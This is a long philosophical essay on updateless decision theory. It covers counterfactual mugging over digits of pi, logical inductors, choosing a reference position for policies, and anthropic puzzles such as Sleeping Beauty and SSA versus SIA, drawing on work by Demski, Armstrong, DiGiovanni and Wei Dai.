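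The answer depends on what each branch would have without a bargain, which Demski sets at $0. But the tails branch can keep its $500 by refusing Omega, so any payment would leave it worse off than no deal, and it has no reason to agree. Demski recognises that the heads branch can offer nothing in return, and supposes that the payments are part of some larger bargain from which both branches gain. Somebody would then have to specify what else that bargain includes.

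## Positions that do not know the facts of logic

The digit in Omega's game differs from the result of a coin toss that the agent missed, although this report has so far treated them alike. The coin could have landed either way, but the fifth decimal of pi follows from the definition of pi, and an agent can work it out without observing anything new. A position that knows arithmetic and still gives "even" a probability of one-half therefore breaks the rules of probability, which ignorance of a coin toss never does.

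*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof. One rule of probability is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Since the fifth decimal of pi is odd, every statement implies that it is odd, including 1 + 1 = 2. So anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain that the digit is odd. The probability that it is even is then 0, below the 1/1001 at which paying Omega breaks even. Refusing is therefore the better policy under every prior that obeys the rules, no matter whose prior it was or how much evidence we remove from it.

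One could relax the rule so that it applies only once someone has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues mention proposals of this kind by Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014. The relaxed rule allows a probability of one-half for "even", but it also allows one in a million until someone finds the proof.

### Belief states that improve with thought

Their own proposal is the logical inductor, a sequence of belief states P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day of computation. A separate process slowly proves theorems, and the inductor has to give sentences sensible probabilities before their proofs arrive. The definition treats each probability as a price. If "the trillionth decimal of pi is even" has a probability of one-half on some day, anyone may buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The sequence is a logical inductor if no trader who uses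 a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum.

The traditional argument for obeying the rules of probability is that otherwise a bettor could win money from you for certain. A bettor who knew the digit could do this to anyone who offered 50-50 odds on whether it was even. A logical inductor only has to withstand bettors with limited computing power, so it can be unsure of a digit that is hard to compute. If no fast program can predict the distant digits of pi, the inductor will learn to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to a given one being a 7 and about 50 per cent to its being even. This is close to the state of mind the mugging requires, in which someone knows a good deal of mathematics but not the digit.

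However, these guarantees concern the long run. On an early day, the inductor might assign probability 1 to two sentences that contradict each other. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its probabilities become consistent in the limit, but they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", partly because the known bounds on how quickly this happens are poor.

Someone who wants a reference position must therefore choose a day on which to take the inductor's beliefs. For the trillionth decimal, there may be a day when the inductor has sensible beliefs about predictors and bets but has not yet computed the digit. Such a day is much harder to find for the fifth decimal, because an inductor that has not yet computed 3.14159 has barely started on arithmetic. Its beliefs may not yet reflect that half of $1,000,000 is more than half of $1,000, which is the only reason to pay.

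An agent who expects a coin toss can write down in advance what to do on heads and what to do on tails. Her later self will know how the coin landed but will reason no better than she does. With mathematics, however, her later self will reason better than she does, and she has to leave instructions for theorems she can't yet imagine. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* compares this to a person directing an AI system more capable than she is. The person can't list the system's responses one by one, so she has to choose a program she doesn't fully understand and hand control to it.

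### An inductor that has seen no theorems

An early attempt to build such a position used a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that has seen no theorems. The agent has two parts. The first uses the universal inductor to choose a policy that covers every list of theorems the agent might be given. The second then proves theorems, and the agent does what the policy prescribes for them. Since the first part has seen no mathematics, one might expect it to be unsure of the value of pi.

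A universal inductor is unsure which mathematical theory describes its world, which is different from being unsure what a calculation will produce. After seeing a long string of digits that matches pi, it expects the match to continue, because a short program generates all of pi. A string that follows pi for about a trillion digits and then departs from it needs a longer program, which must also specify where the change occurs. Specifying an arbitrary position that far out takes about 40 bits, and if each bit halves the weight, the departure gets roughly one chance in a trillion. At those odds, a policy of paying $1,000 for a possible $1,000,000 has an expected loss of almost $1,000.

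*Doubts about Updatelessness* examines what this agent does when Omega bets on a distant binary digit of a mathematical constant. Omega asks for $1 if the digit is 0. If it is 1, Omega gives $2 to an agent who would have paid had it been 0. The inductor is nearly certain of the digit beforehand. If the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth about $2, so the agent adopts it, knowing that Omega will never ask her to pay. If it is 0, the policy is worth about minus $1, so she refuses. The post calls this the best outcome, because she collects the real rewards and never pays for one that isn't real. Over many digits, half of them 1, she would average $1 a game, while someone who always paid would average 50 cents.

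Whether she does this well depends on how Omega imagines the other case. When the digit is 1, Omega must work out what she would do if it were 0. If Omega tells an imagined copy of her that the digit is 0 but leaves the copy's calculations alone, the copy calculates that the digit is 1, realises that she is in an impossible scenario, and pays. But Omega might alter the copy's calculations as well. The copy then believes that the digit is 0 and refuses, and the real agent gets nothing.

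Mathematics does not determine which of these is the correct way to imagine a different digit. The traders inside an inductor compute pi by every fast method. Some use standard formulas, some use random sampling, and others work in encrypted form or check themselves for tampering. To make the change consistent, Omega would have to alter everything connected with each of these methods, and eventually all of mathematics. If Omega alters only the obvious calculations and two inductors have practically the same beliefs, the one whose calculations are harder to recognise gets the money. The post concludes that the problem is unfair because Omega rewards how an agent thinks rather than what she would do.

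A reader of an older post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, had noticed the same gap. If the digit is odd, there seems to be no answer to what the agent would have done if it had been even and she had checked, because a correct check would have shown that it was odd. Another reader suggested that Omega could compare proofs. "If the digit is even, she pays" and "if the digit is even, she refuses" are both true when the digit is odd, and Omega could go by whichever has the shorter proof. This works when the digit is hard to compute and the agent is simple. But if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, both statements also have very short proofs, and her reward depends on which happens to be shorter.

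### Updating on what the predictor keeps fixed

*Doubts about Updatelessness* also contains a useful suggestion about what the position should know. Suppose Omega plays the same game, with $1 and $2, on a random bit. The agent may first look at a second bit, which matches the random one 75 per cent of the time. If she never looks and always pays, she averages 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If she looks, she can pay when the second bit is 1 and refuse when it is 0. Paying when it is 1 is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. The second bit is 1 half the time, so she averages about $0.63.

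Looking helps her only if Omega leaves the second bit unchanged when it imagines the other outcome. If Omega changes that bit along with the random one, she should choose her policy before looking. *Doubts about Updatelessness* generalises this into a rule that the agent should first learn everything that stays the same in the predictor's imagined case and then choose a policy. The proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it does not strictly cover uncertainty about mathematics.

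This rule would settle which of her other beliefs the agent should give up along with the fifth decimal of pi. She keeps the sixth, for example, if Omega's imagined world keeps it. But the contents of her reference position would then depend on how Omega works. If Omega predicts her only by reading her old letters, it may never imagine a different pi, and then the rule would not tell her to give up any belief about pi.

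### Choosing a day

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski 2017) takes a more direct approach. An agent who can run a logical inductor for *n* days first chooses a policy using the inductor's beliefs from a much earlier day, *f*(*n*). The policy determines how she uses the beliefs of day *n*, so she can still benefit from what she works out later. She pays Omega if the inductor has not computed the digit by day *f*(*n*).

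Suppose the inductor settles a digit on day 1,000,000. If *f*(*n*) is the square root of *n*, an agent pays as long as she has run the inductor for less than a trillion days. If *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, she pays until day 2^1,000,000, which is practically always. But if the inductor settles the digit on day 10, she refuses under the logarithm once she has passed day 1,024. To keep paying on easier digits, she needs an *f* that grows more slowly, which means using cruder beliefs to choose her policies.

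Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it gives no guidance on choosing *f*. He sees a series of views of the same problem, each from a different amount of computation, and none stands out as the correct one. It is also hard to tell, on an early day, whether that day is early enough. Proving that a digit has no short calculation is usually at least as hard as finding the digit, although an inductor might guess that none exists after failing with similar digits.

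In the comments, Richard Ngo asks whether the agent could use her beliefs from a still earlier day, *f*(*f*(*n*)), to decide how to use those from day *f*(*n*). Martín Soto answers that extra layers protect the agent from more of the facts she should ignore, but also give more influence to her silliest beliefs. He argues that no general rule can avoid both learning too little, which leaves her beliefs chaotic, and learning too much, which reveals the answer, unless she already knows which information she wants. She could know that only by thinking about it at length, and so learning too much, or by starting with the right prior by luck. Demski would rather look for a way to respect human intuitions about what to ignore.

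Soto's argument shows that no rule works for every agent and every problem, but a particular game may still have a good choice of day. Many days would work for a game about the trillionth decimal, though there may be no good one for the fifth.

### A hundred payments for one digit

Demski described the mugging that never ends in the 2024 post *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. In the same post, Demski asks readers who are still happy to pay to imagine that the coin is replaced with one binary digit of pi, the same digit every week.

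At $100 a week, the agent has given Omega $10,000 after 100 weeks. If the digit had been different, she would have received $10,000 a week, or $1,000,000 in all. From a position that gives each value of the digit one-half, the policy is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $495,000,

exactly 100 times the value of a single round. Since the cost and the missed reward grow at the same rate, paying breaks even at a probability of 1/101 in the first week and in every later one.

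Demski's remedy is to judge each demand by earlier beliefs, which could be those the agent held 50 weeks before. Omega told her the digit in week 1, so she first uses that knowledge to judge the demand in week 51. She refuses that demand, but she has already paid $5,000. An imaginary critic in the post replies that an updateless agent gives up money in one branch only when her prior gives her a good reason, and that an agent who stops paying is ignoring that reason. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior need not be a good one.

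The critic also argues that any agent who is going to update has an incentive to rewrite herself beforehand so that she won't. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles, meaning that it would itself survive such rewriting. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched tiling results for several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust*, and these strengthen the critic's argument where their conditions hold.

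One of the conditions under discussion directly concerns mathematics. A commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that a person who programs an AI system to take some action resembles other people deciding what to program, while the system that takes the action a thousand years later, with far more computing power, may resemble other advanced systems instead. If the two choices are evidence about different things, the programmer may not want the system to decide as UDT would. Demski accepts that ruling this out requires a big assumption, but thinks a theory of this kind has to make it.

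Readers disagreed about the hundred payments too. One saw nothing wrong with paying forever. Another would pay for the coin indefinitely but was inclined never to pay for the digit, since a world with a different digit would conflict with other things we know. A third compared the game to a single mugging paid in installments. This comparison seems sound, because Omega could have asked once for $10,000 against a possible $1,000,000, and spreading the cost over two years does not make the bargain worse. So repetition alone is no argument against paying, though it gives the agent plenty of time to notice whether she cares about the world she is paying for. Demski later conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his doubts.

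### Caring about a world where pi is different

When Omega's reward depends on a coin toss, an agent may pay because she cares about the world where the coin landed heads. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* argues that she cannot sensibly care in the same way about a world where a digit is different. Once she knows the digit, she knows that Omega rewards her in no possible world, so there is no one who would benefit. A reader of the older post on logical probabilities similarly objected that a person can care about things, including abstract structures, but a false sentence of arithmetic does not describe any structure for her to care about.

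*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* presents the best case for paying anyway, starting from ordinary uncertainty. An AI system that doesn't yet know the millionth digit of pi has to write a program that will face Omega and be able to compute the digit. The system receives the winnings, and its only decision is whether the program should pay. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 on one parity and loses $100 on the other. Since the system considers the two parities equally likely, it should accept. To agree with the system that wrote it, the program must still pay even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

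The author system never cared about an impossible world, because as far as it knew, the digit could be either even or odd. But the argument, like Son of X's commitment, applies only to digits that were unknown at the time, so it gives the lullaby child no reason to pay.

She might find one in another possible world. *Disentangling* notes that there may be a world in which Omega bet on the opposite parity. The fifth decimal is odd there too, but Omega asks for money if the digit is even and, if it is odd, rewards those it predicts would have paid. Someone just like her could receive $1,000,000 there if Omega predicts that she would pay when asked. Let *m* be how much she values a dollar in that world relative to a dollar in her own, allowing for her doubts about whether the other world exists. If her paying here goes together with a prediction of payment there, paying is worth *m* × $1,000,000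 − $1,000, which is positive when *m* is above 1/1000.

This reply replaces the digit with an ordinary contingent fact, which side Omega took. The other predictor still has to imagine an impossible world to consider what she would do if the digit were even, but nobody has to value what happens in that world.

The reply also depends on how Omega chose its side. If it tossed a coin, there could well be a world where it chose the other one. But suppose Omega always asks for money on whichever parity the hundredth decimal of pi has. Then every Omega that follows this rule takes the same side in every possible world. *Disentangling* warns that a fixed process like this could choose the fact in question in many problems about logic. In such a case, the agent would have to give enough weight to predictors that follow other rules to justify paying $1,000.

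### The average of all the impossible gods

Carlsmith jokes about an unborn soul that, choosing its policies before it enters the world, considers carving the desert into statues of square circles and burning itself at the stake to please the average of all logically impossible gods. An agent who pays Omega for the sake of a world where pi is different must give weight to at least one impossible world. In another impossible world, a square circle rules the universe and rewards sculptors. Suppose the agent gives this world one chance in a billion, and the god's reward is worth a trillion dollars to her. Then carving a statue has an expected value of $1,000, as much as Omega is asking for, and a larger reward could make carving worth more than paying Omega. If she wants to pay Omega and skip the statues, she needs a rule that gives weight to the world with a different pi but not to the one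 ruled by a square circle.

The rule can't come from consistency, because neither world is consistent. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so if she adds "the fifth decimal is even" to the axioms of arithmetic and draws all the consequences, she can derive both that the square circle reigns and that it doesn't.

She might hope that the gods cancel out, because for every god who rewards statues there is another who punishes them. One of Demski's readers made this point about a less exotic case, a merely improbable Lizard World whose inhabitants reward people for refusing Omega. Such worlds would affect her policy only if they had more weight than their opposites. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he doubted that everything cancels. With a trillion dollars at stake, a difference of one in a billion between the probabilities of two gods is enough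 to decide whether she carves a statue.

A more promising rule is to count an impossible world only if nobody could refute it within a set amount of computation. Judging from an early day of a logical inductor has roughly this effect. The rule quickly excludes worlds with square circles, because the contradiction is a few steps from the definition, while a world with a different trillionth decimal survives for a long time. But a different fifth decimal is also easy to refute. If the agent sets the limit low enough that it would pay Omega over that digit, it also readmits many other absurd worlds that take a little work to refute, and some of those may contain gods.

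She could instead count an impossible world only when something real imagines what she would do there and acts on the answer, a rule in the spirit of *Doubts about Updatelessness*. Omega meets this condition and the square circle doesn't, so the rule removes the reason for the statues, but it also removes most of the reason to pay. If the digit is odd, Omega has already come to collect in the real world, and nothing it imagines about her will earn her anything there. She has reason to pay only if she might be the one Omega is imagining, or if some other real predictor has taken the opposite side.

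The most recent criticism concerns cases where an agent's early beliefs about mathematics are wrong. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 post, argues that an updateful agent with a reasonable prior will usually recover from her mistakes as she learns. An updateless agent who also keeps her old beliefs about logic may follow a stupid strategy forever, just because she was once wrong about mathematics. The post leaves open the possibility that some prior could make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is clever enough to choose good ones, but it doesn't offer one.

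The post's preferred alternative is Son of EDT, whose commitments would draw on all the mathematics the agent knew when she made them. She is still in danger if she can rewrite herself as soon as she comes into existence, when she knows almost nothing. The post expresses the hope that she would need to do a lot of mathematics before it occurred to her to rewrite herself.

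## Positions from before the agent exists

An agent can rewrite herself in her first moment of life, but some puzzles seem to call for a position from before that moment, because the predictor's forecast decides whether she will exist. Only an unborn soul could hold that position. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, objects by asking what features such a soul has and in what order it got them. Anyone who wants to use the position has to answer him by deciding whether the soul can fail to be born, whom it might become and what it wants.

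### A soul that might never be born

In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, Omega offers the agent two boxes with $100 in each. She may take both or only the second. Omega then tells her that Prometheus, the god who made her, looked through blueprints of possible embryos and created only those he expected to grow up to take one box. Taking only one box costs her $100, and she will go on existing whatever she does.

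Let *V* be what her life is worth to her and *c* what she loses by doing what her maker wanted, and suppose that he predicts perfectly. If the reference position leaves open whether she exists, and a world without her counts as zero, a policy of complying is worth *V* − *c* and a policy of refusing is worth 0, so complying is better whenever *V* is greater than *c*. If the position includes the fact that she exists, complying is still worth *V* − *c*, but refusing is worth *V*, so she should refuse however small *c* is.

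An imperfect maker changes the threshold. If he is right with probability *a*, whichever policy she has, paying is worth *a*(*V* − *c*) and refusing is worth (1 − *a*)*V*. When *a* is above one-half, paying is better if *V* is greater than *ac* / (2*a* − 1). At 90 per cent accuracy, her life must be worth more than 1.125 times the cost, and at 60 per cent, more than three times the cost.

Aris Katsaris, a reader of the essay, asked what people who take one box would do if Prometheus wanted them to mutilate themselves horribly instead of taking a million dollars. If Prometheus, their maker, is right 99.99 per cent of the time, nearly everybody who faces this choice will choose mutilation. Katsaris would take the money, because he already knows which kind of person he is. His reasoning is sound from the position he is judging from, which takes his existence as given.

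The case for leaving one's own existence out of a decision starts from how a maker decides whether to create someone. He predicts what the person on a blueprint would do by working out how she would reason. If she would think "I exist, so I lose nothing by refusing", he predicts that she would refuse and doesn't create her. Her reasoning therefore makes a difference even when the premise that she exists is false. She can't reason this way only when she exists, because the blueprint has one way of reasoning for both cases. But this shows only that a policy of refusing keeps some people from existing. Whether they lose anything depends on what non-existence is worth.

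If never existing is worth *z* to her, paying is better only when *V* − *c* is greater than *z*. In most choices, adding the same number to every utility changes nothing. Here it can change the answer if we add it to the value of every life but not to *z*. For example, if *V* is 50, *c* is 100 and *z* is 0, paying leaves her with −50, so she should prefer never to exist. If we add 100 to the value of every life but leave *z* at 0, paying appears to leave her with 50. Whoever specifies the position therefore has to say where the zero is, which an ordinary theory of choice never required.

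Some people would hate to stop existing but, as the essay notes, wouldn't mind never having existed. If they mean that never having existed is as good as existing, then *z* equals *V*, and they should refuse. They might instead mean that non-existence has no value, good or bad, because there is nobody for it to happen to. In that case *z* is undefined. With a perfect maker, a policy of refusing then leads to a world with no defined value, so the two policies can't be ranked from this position.

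One repair is to ignore the worlds where she does not exist and average over the rest. If the maker is right 99 per cent of the time, a policy of refusing lets her exist in only 1 per cent of cases, but her life in those cases is worth *V*, while a payer's life is worth *V* − *c*. She therefore refuses, as she would have if she had judged the policies from a position that included her existence as a given. If the maker is perfect, there are no worlds where a refuser exists, so her average is zero divided by zero.

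### When her presence is news about something else

Defenders of updatelessness cite a case in which reasoning from one's own presence goes badly wrong. In a milder version, Omega put the agent to sleep long ago and wakes her in the year 2100. By then humanity has either flourished or died out, and she thinks these equally likely. Omega may hand her a button that would make her ill for the rest of her life. It does so only if humanity flourished and it predicted that she would press the button, or if humanity died out and it predicted that she would not. Its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, and she now holds the button.

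If she updates on having the button, humanity is 99 per cent likely to have flourished given that she presses it, and 1 per cent likely given that she doesn't. Suppose that humanity's survival is worth 1,000 to her and the illness is worth -1. Pressing then seems to be worth 989 and not pressing 10. But her choice affects only whether she falls ill and which of the two histories contains a version of her with a button, not whether humanity survived. Judged from before she had the button, survival contributes 500 under either policy, and a policy of pressing subtracts 0.5 because she gets the button half the time, so she should leave it alone.

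It doesn't help to keep the original probabilities and assign zero value to every world in which nobody holds the button. Pressing is then worth about 494 and not pressing 5, because humanity's survival counts only in worlds where she is there with the button. Assigning zero might suit someone who cares only about her own life, but it is clearly wrong for anyone who wants humanity to survive in her absence.

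### Fathers and sons

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues against functional decision theory (FDT) with the example of a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would quite probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz thinks this is absurd, since a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) in the man's place would have a much better life.

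The calculation is the same as in the Prometheus case, with a father in place of the maker. Suppose a childless life is worth 100, a life with children 10, and never existing 0. From a position that leaves the son's existence open, if father and son choose alike 95 per cent of the time, having children has an expected value of 9.5 and not having them 5. At 90 per cent the values are 9 and 10, so the son should stay childless.

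One of Schwarz's readers argued that the case is impossible because the father must have had the same reason to have children, as must the grandfather, and so on back to a first ancestor whose existence didn't depend on anyone's choice. That ancestor had no reason to make himself miserable by having children, so the family would never have begun. Schwarz replied that he had not meant the choices to match with certainty, so the case is possible. He added that he saw no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in it.

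There may be a position from before the agent exists, if we count people who would otherwise not have lived. A son who stays childless has a life worth 100. If he and his descendants all have children, each gets a life worth only 10, but their combined value reaches 100 after ten generations and keeps growing. The total therefore favours FDT in the long run, while the average favours CDT. A soul that might be born anywhere in this family would need to know whether it cares about the total or the average.

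*You're in Newcomb's Box* extends the argument to evolution. Natural selection made us because our ancestors had many children, so perhaps anyone who takes one box should have as many children as possible. Several readers refuted this in response to the essay's challenge. Natural selection does not predict what anyone will do, and a person who stays childless does not make her ancestors childless. This objection does not apply to Schwarz's case, because the father supposedly reasoned as his son does.

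### Whom the soul might become

A policy can also affect how many copies of an agent exist. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov imagines five rooms, numbered on the outside, in which copies of the agent each write a whole number on a blackboard. A room contains a copy only if the room's number is within one of the number the agent would write. If she would write 3, there are three copies of her, and if she would write 7, there are none.

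A simpler case has one coin and no predictor. On heads, a machine creates one person, and on tails it creates two, in separate and identical rooms. Each person knows the setup but can't see the coin. What probability should she give to heads? Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she keeps the ordinary probability of each world and reasons as if she were picked at random from the people who actually exist in it and count as relevantly like her (her reference class). The person picked would be in a room whichever way the coin landed, so heads stays at 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were picked at random from everyone who might exist. There is one possible person on heads and two on tails, so heads gets 1/3.

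Critics understandably charge that both rules rely on a picture of souls waiting for bodies. Suppose that *N* souls are waiting, and the machine draws one on heads and two on tails. A given soul has a 1/*N* chance of getting a body on heads and a 2/*N* chance on tails. If it wakes up in a body, it should think tails twice as likely as heads, which is the SIA answer. Suppose instead that one soul is bound to get a body however the coin lands. It learns nothing from having one, so its probability for heads stays at 1/2, as under SSA. The two rules therefore seem to differ on whether the soul could have failed to get a body.

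Defenders of the rules don't have to believe in the souls. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) starts from a first-person perspective and asks how likely that perspective was to exist in a given world, and which of that world's observers it would then belong to. If it was certain to exist in any suitable world, the result is SSA. If it was more likely to exist where there are more observers, the result is SIA. DiGiovanni calls the chance that the perspective would exist a strange quantity, and it is the same quantity that the waiting souls were meant to explain.

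There may also be no fact about whom a soul will become. Nate Soares makes a related point in *notes on can you control the past* about someone who has tossed a quantum coin and not yet looked at it. Looking will split the tosser into a person who saw heads and a person who saw tails. Soares thinks it is a mistake to ask before the split which of them the tosser is, because they share one past. But the tosser exists before the split, whereas the people in the two rooms have no shared past self.

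### Deciding without the probabilities

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets aside the dispute about probabilities and asks what each person should do. A machine offers everyone in the rooms a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and Armstrong asks for the highest price, *x*, that they should pay. They are identical, so if there are two of them, either both buy or both refuse.

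Suppose that they value total welfare. On heads, one person loses *x*. On tails, two people each gain 1 − *x*. A policy of buying is worth

½(−*x*) + ½ · 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive below £2/3. If they value average welfare, the two gains on tails count as one, and the policy is worth

½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

which is positive below £1/2. The first price is what one would expect from someone who accepts SIA, and the second from someone who accepts SSA. But Armstrong used only the ordinary probability of the coin, and the difference came from what the people care about.

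The average also depends on who else is included in it. If the people in the rooms care equally about ten outsiders, the break-even price rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches £2/3 as the number of outsiders grows. SSA has a similar weakness, because enlarging the reference class moves its answers towards those of SIA.

Armstrong applies the same treatment to the presumptuous philosopher, whom Nick Bostrom invented as an objection to SIA. Physics leaves open whether the universe has a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and the philosopher will bet at enormous odds on the larger number just because he exists. In Armstrong's version, one philosopher lives in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion live in the larger. If each cares only about himself, he should bet at even odds. If he values total welfare, the enormous odds are reasonable, because a winning bet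 in the larger universe benefits a trillion trillion people.

The calculation is done from the point of view of someone before the coin toss. In Sleeping Beauty, the best-known version of the puzzle, that person exists. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. On Sunday she can commit to a price. In the version with two rooms, nobody existed before the toss, so nobody could commit to one.

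Armstrong replaces the commitment with a principle he calls irrelevant outside details. If identical agents face identical choices, with identical consequences and probabilities, they should decide alike, however their situations came about. So the people in the rooms should act as though the machine had copied them from an earlier Beauty. To support this, he imagines that Beauty wakes with her preferences and knowledge but no memory of her life before Monday. Someone offers to restore those memories, for a price, just long enough for her to decide about the ticket. It seems she shouldn't pay, since nothing in them would help her decide.

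This is plausible if the memories are only information. It is harder to accept if Beauty made a commitment on Sunday that changed how her later selves decide, because nobody changed the people in the rooms. They will buy at the same price if they happen to have the dispositions that Beauty would have given herself. Otherwise, it is not clear that the two cases contain identical agents, as the principle requires.

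### Updating on one's existence anyway

DiGiovanni defends the opposite view, that an agent should use the fact that it exists. In one argument against this, Beauty is offered two bets. On Sunday she can win $17 on heads or lose $14 on tails, which is worth $1.50 on average. At each waking she can lose $19 on heads or win $6 on tails. If she follows EDT and SIA, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win twice if the coin landed tails, so the second bet seems worth (1/3)(−$19) + (2/3)($12), or about $1.67. She takes both bets and loses $2 however the coin landed.

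DiGiovanni replies that if Sleeping Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet and so avoid a certain loss. If she can't, she will wake up believing that tails is likely, and the second bet is good given that belief. She has no reason to turn it down then just because the two bets together looked bad on Sunday. People who never held such an earlier position have even less reason to defer to it.

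If the people in the two rooms follow EDT and SIA and value total welfare, buying seems to them to be worth (1/3)(−*x*) + (2/3) · 2(1 − *x*), so they will pay up to 80p. Judged from before the toss, the policy of buying at 75p loses an average of 12.5p. Critics call this double counting, because tails gets extra weight once for having more people and again because all of them win. DiGiovanni would answer that both facts are true and that nobody was there before the toss to suffer the loss.

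He also objects to choosing a rule for beliefs by how well it pays. Which rule avoids sure losses can depend on the agent's decision theory and on whether she cares about her copies, and it would be odd if her opinion about a coin depended on how generous she was. I think this is his strongest point, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong, who assigns no such probability and lets generosity change only the price she would pay.

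Wei Dai raised a different worry in the comments. Agents who can rewrite themselves will often make themselves updateless, so eventually hardly anyone will be updating, which is strange if updating is correct. DiGiovanni answered that those agents will have had predecessors who bound them, and he has none. Dai then imagined DiGiovanni deciding to become updateless and choosing which of his past beliefs to return to. DiGiovanni could reason that he would have bound himself at fifteen if he had heard of the idea, and treat it as an accident that he didn't. Judging by his current views, DiGiovanni sees no mistake there to correct. They disagree about whether people can be bound by commitments they would have made but didn't, and this is as hard to settle for a soul as for a nine-year-old.

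### What the soul wants

Giving the soul the agent's present values works if she cares about something other than herself. If all she wants is for there to be more trees, the soul can want that too without knowing whom it will become. It can also handle Prometheus without assigning a value to non-existence. If she would plant 500 trees in her lifetime and paying him means 100 fewer, then paying adds 400 trees to the world, compared with none if she refuses. Armstrong's agents with an impersonal cause likewise pay up to £2/3 for the ticket, whether or not anyone existed before the toss.

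Concern for other people goes back almost as easily, though somebody has to choose between the total and the average. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that a person who makes a moral judgment about a society should choose as if she had an equal chance of being each of its members, with that member's tastes as well as circumstances. For a soul that is sure to be born, this means valuing average welfare, so it would pay up to 50p for the ticket. If it is one of *N* souls in a queue and can miss out, its expected gain is

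½ · (1/*N*)(−*x*) + ½ · (2/*N*)(1 − *x*) = (2 − 3*x*) / 2*N*,

and it would pay up to £2/3, like someone who values the total. So whoever decides whether the soul can fail to be born has also decided part of what it wants. A soul that is sure of some body or other has no stake in whether Prometheus uses one blueprint or the next.

An impartial soul must also compare lives that people lead by different standards, such as a monk's and a gambler's. Harsanyi thought that people who understood well enough how tastes arise would agree on the comparison. The political philosopher Michael Sandel, criticizing Rawls, doubted that a self without attachments could choose anything, because people deliberate from loyalties and convictions that partly make them who they are. One reply is to give the soul a few all-purpose wants, such as for health and money. That is enough for it to want Omega's million,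 but not enough for it to judge whether a year of the monk's life is worth more than a year of the gambler's.

Attachments also change when policies are judged from before the agent exists. A mother may be willing to do anything for her daughter, but a soul that has no daughter can't share that attachment. It can at most want every parent to favour their own child. Suppose that each of two mothers can give either 1 unit of a good to her own daughter or 2 units to the other's. The soul would want both mothers to give to the other's daughter, since it might turn out to be either mother. Once each mother has a daughter, she would rather give her own daughter the 1 unit.

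Self-interest is harder to apply from a position before the agent exists, because "me" has no fixed meaning there. Armstrong compares two nationalists who both believe in "my country, right or wrong" but may want opposite things if they come from different countries. A soul that held this belief without having a country would not want anything in particular.

His two kinds of selfish agent show how much depends on how "selfish" is defined. The people in the rooms are Beauty and Snow White, and on heads the machine creates one of them at random. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty. A psychologically selfish Beauty also cares about Snow White if she is the one created on heads, because the two are just alike, but on tails she ignores Snow White.

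| World | Chance | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The zero is what a world without Beauty is worth to her. Any other number would give the same price, because buying the ticket doesn't change who exists. The price does depend on the order in which the soul got its features, which Carlsmith asks about. If the soul is Beauty before the coin lands, it might not get a body on heads, and it pays up to £2/3. If the coin lands first and the soul then goes into one of the bodies that exist, it pays up to £1/2. Armstrong thinks that selfishness is not a stable concept, and he doubts that a veil of ignorance can hide from someone whether she exists.

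Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* reaches a similar difficulty by considering the design of artificial agents. A selfish agent might value only what it perceives, have a detailed description of itself written into its goals from the start, or begin by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about those who haven't made the same one. Dai notes that the first and third kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and that people are not of the second kind, since nobody is born with such a description in their brain. If an agent of the third kind goes back to the values it had before its first observation, it is no longer selfish.

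Problems can arise even when an agent judges policies from a time when she already exists. Dai imagines an egoist who is about to be copied, after which one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other. Before the copying, she has an even chance of being either copy, so she values the first option at 0.5 and the second at 1, and wants the copy that chooses to be generous. But that copy is also an egoist, and keeps the 1 unit. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai observes that UDT avoids this conflict only by assuming that the agent has no values defined in terms of "me", although people seem to have them. He also asks where an agent's preference for one rule about her own existence over another would come from, if such rules are really preferences.

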